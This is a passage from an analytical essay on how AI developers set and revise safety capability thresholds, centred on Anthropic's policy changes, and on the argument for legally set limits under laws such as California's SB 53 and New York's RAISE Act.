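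In an earlier case, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It first applied its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Anthropic argued that such theft contributed little to the risk in question, which came mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether this analysis or the approaching deadline prompted the change.

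Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research provides some evidence that not every revision deserves suspicion. In February 2026, the threshold referred to compressing two years of past AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded the case where AI tools sped up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. These changes ruled out some easier ways to meet the threshold, yet Anthropic declared in November that it had met it. This fits the lead author's claim that a company finds it easier to admit crossing a threshold when the consequences are lighter. But this is only one case, and Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for investors, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks.

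The declaration did not reassure the Future of Life Institute or its chair, Max Tegmark. Both criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### The case for limits set by government

A developer that bears only part of the harm will tolerate more risk than the public should, whether it fixes its thresholds in advance or judges case by case. A legal limit can address this. It can also solve the problem of competition, because a company that has to pause under the law knows that its rivals face the same limit.

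A company that acts at its own discretion can be cautious, but it also decides how cautious to be, and may choose much less caution than it recommends. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, but he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait that Anthropic adopted on its own is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommended. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay.

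The laws now in place leave the choice of threshold to developers. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework. The numbers in SB 53 determine which companies and harms it covers, but neither law sets a test score or uplift level at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

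Companies can also separate their legal duties from their more ambitious policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and a separate compliance framework deals with legal definitions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that this framework has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

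A legislature would struggle to write a good threshold score into law. Anthropic revised one threshold within three months and another twice within five months, and a statute can rarely change that fast. But lawmakers could set the tolerable risk, or create a body to judge each developer's case, and leave the tests to specialists. The lead author of Anthropic's policy favours a system inspired by medicines regulation, in which developers choose their methods but must show that the risk is low. According to the policy, third-party oversight is probably the best way to implement its recommendations. Williams and Freund reply that a company with this view should campaign harder for strong regulation.

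Companies also try to shape the law that would bind them, so a limit set by government is not necessarily independent of them. thezvi describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei used his November essay to propose five elements as a minimum for legislation and to oppose broad federal override of state laws.

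### What evidence would change minds?

Supporters of fixed thresholds and supporters of case-by-case judgement disagree partly about whether tests can clearly show that a model has crossed a threshold. Researchers could check this by giving several independent teams the same evidence about a model and asking each whether the model has crossed a given threshold. If the teams mostly agreed, a company that called such evidence ambiguous would look more like it was reluctant to decide. If their answers differed, a fixed threshold would only hide the disagreement. METR's different view of Anthropic's early-warning threshold is weak evidence that the teams would disagree.

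They also disagree about whether companies will keep their promises under pressure. If a company held back a profitable model because of a threshold it had set years earlier, while its competitors went ahead, that would be strong evidence for committing in advance. Anthropic removed its promise to pause before the promise had forced it to do so, which is evidence against. Its ASL-3 safeguards are a partial success, since the company kept that commitment when the burden was moderate.

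The case for published assessments would be stronger if the company published a Risk Report with a conclusion that hurt it, then acted on that conclusion. A long series of low risk estimates would be weaker evidence, because either a safe company or a self-serving one could produce it. Readers could distinguish the two more easily if outside reviewers saw the same evidence and published their own estimates.

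The main uncertainty about government limits is whether the regulator would be competent. A regulator that could revise its tests between model generations, and that sometimes refused a release for reasons independent experts accepted, would answer most of the objections. A regulator that approved every model, or enforced tests that every model passed, would delay releases and give false reassurance.

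A developer could fix the default response, the deadline and the reviewers in advance but leave the choice of tests open. Heron's developer, for instance, might promise to apply its filter whenever two of three named outside reviewers cannot rule out within 30 days that Heron has reached the threshold. The reviewers could use whatever tests were best at the time. This would work well for a filter but much less well for a halt to development, because the developer would still have a strong reason to abandon the promise if its competitors had not made the same one.
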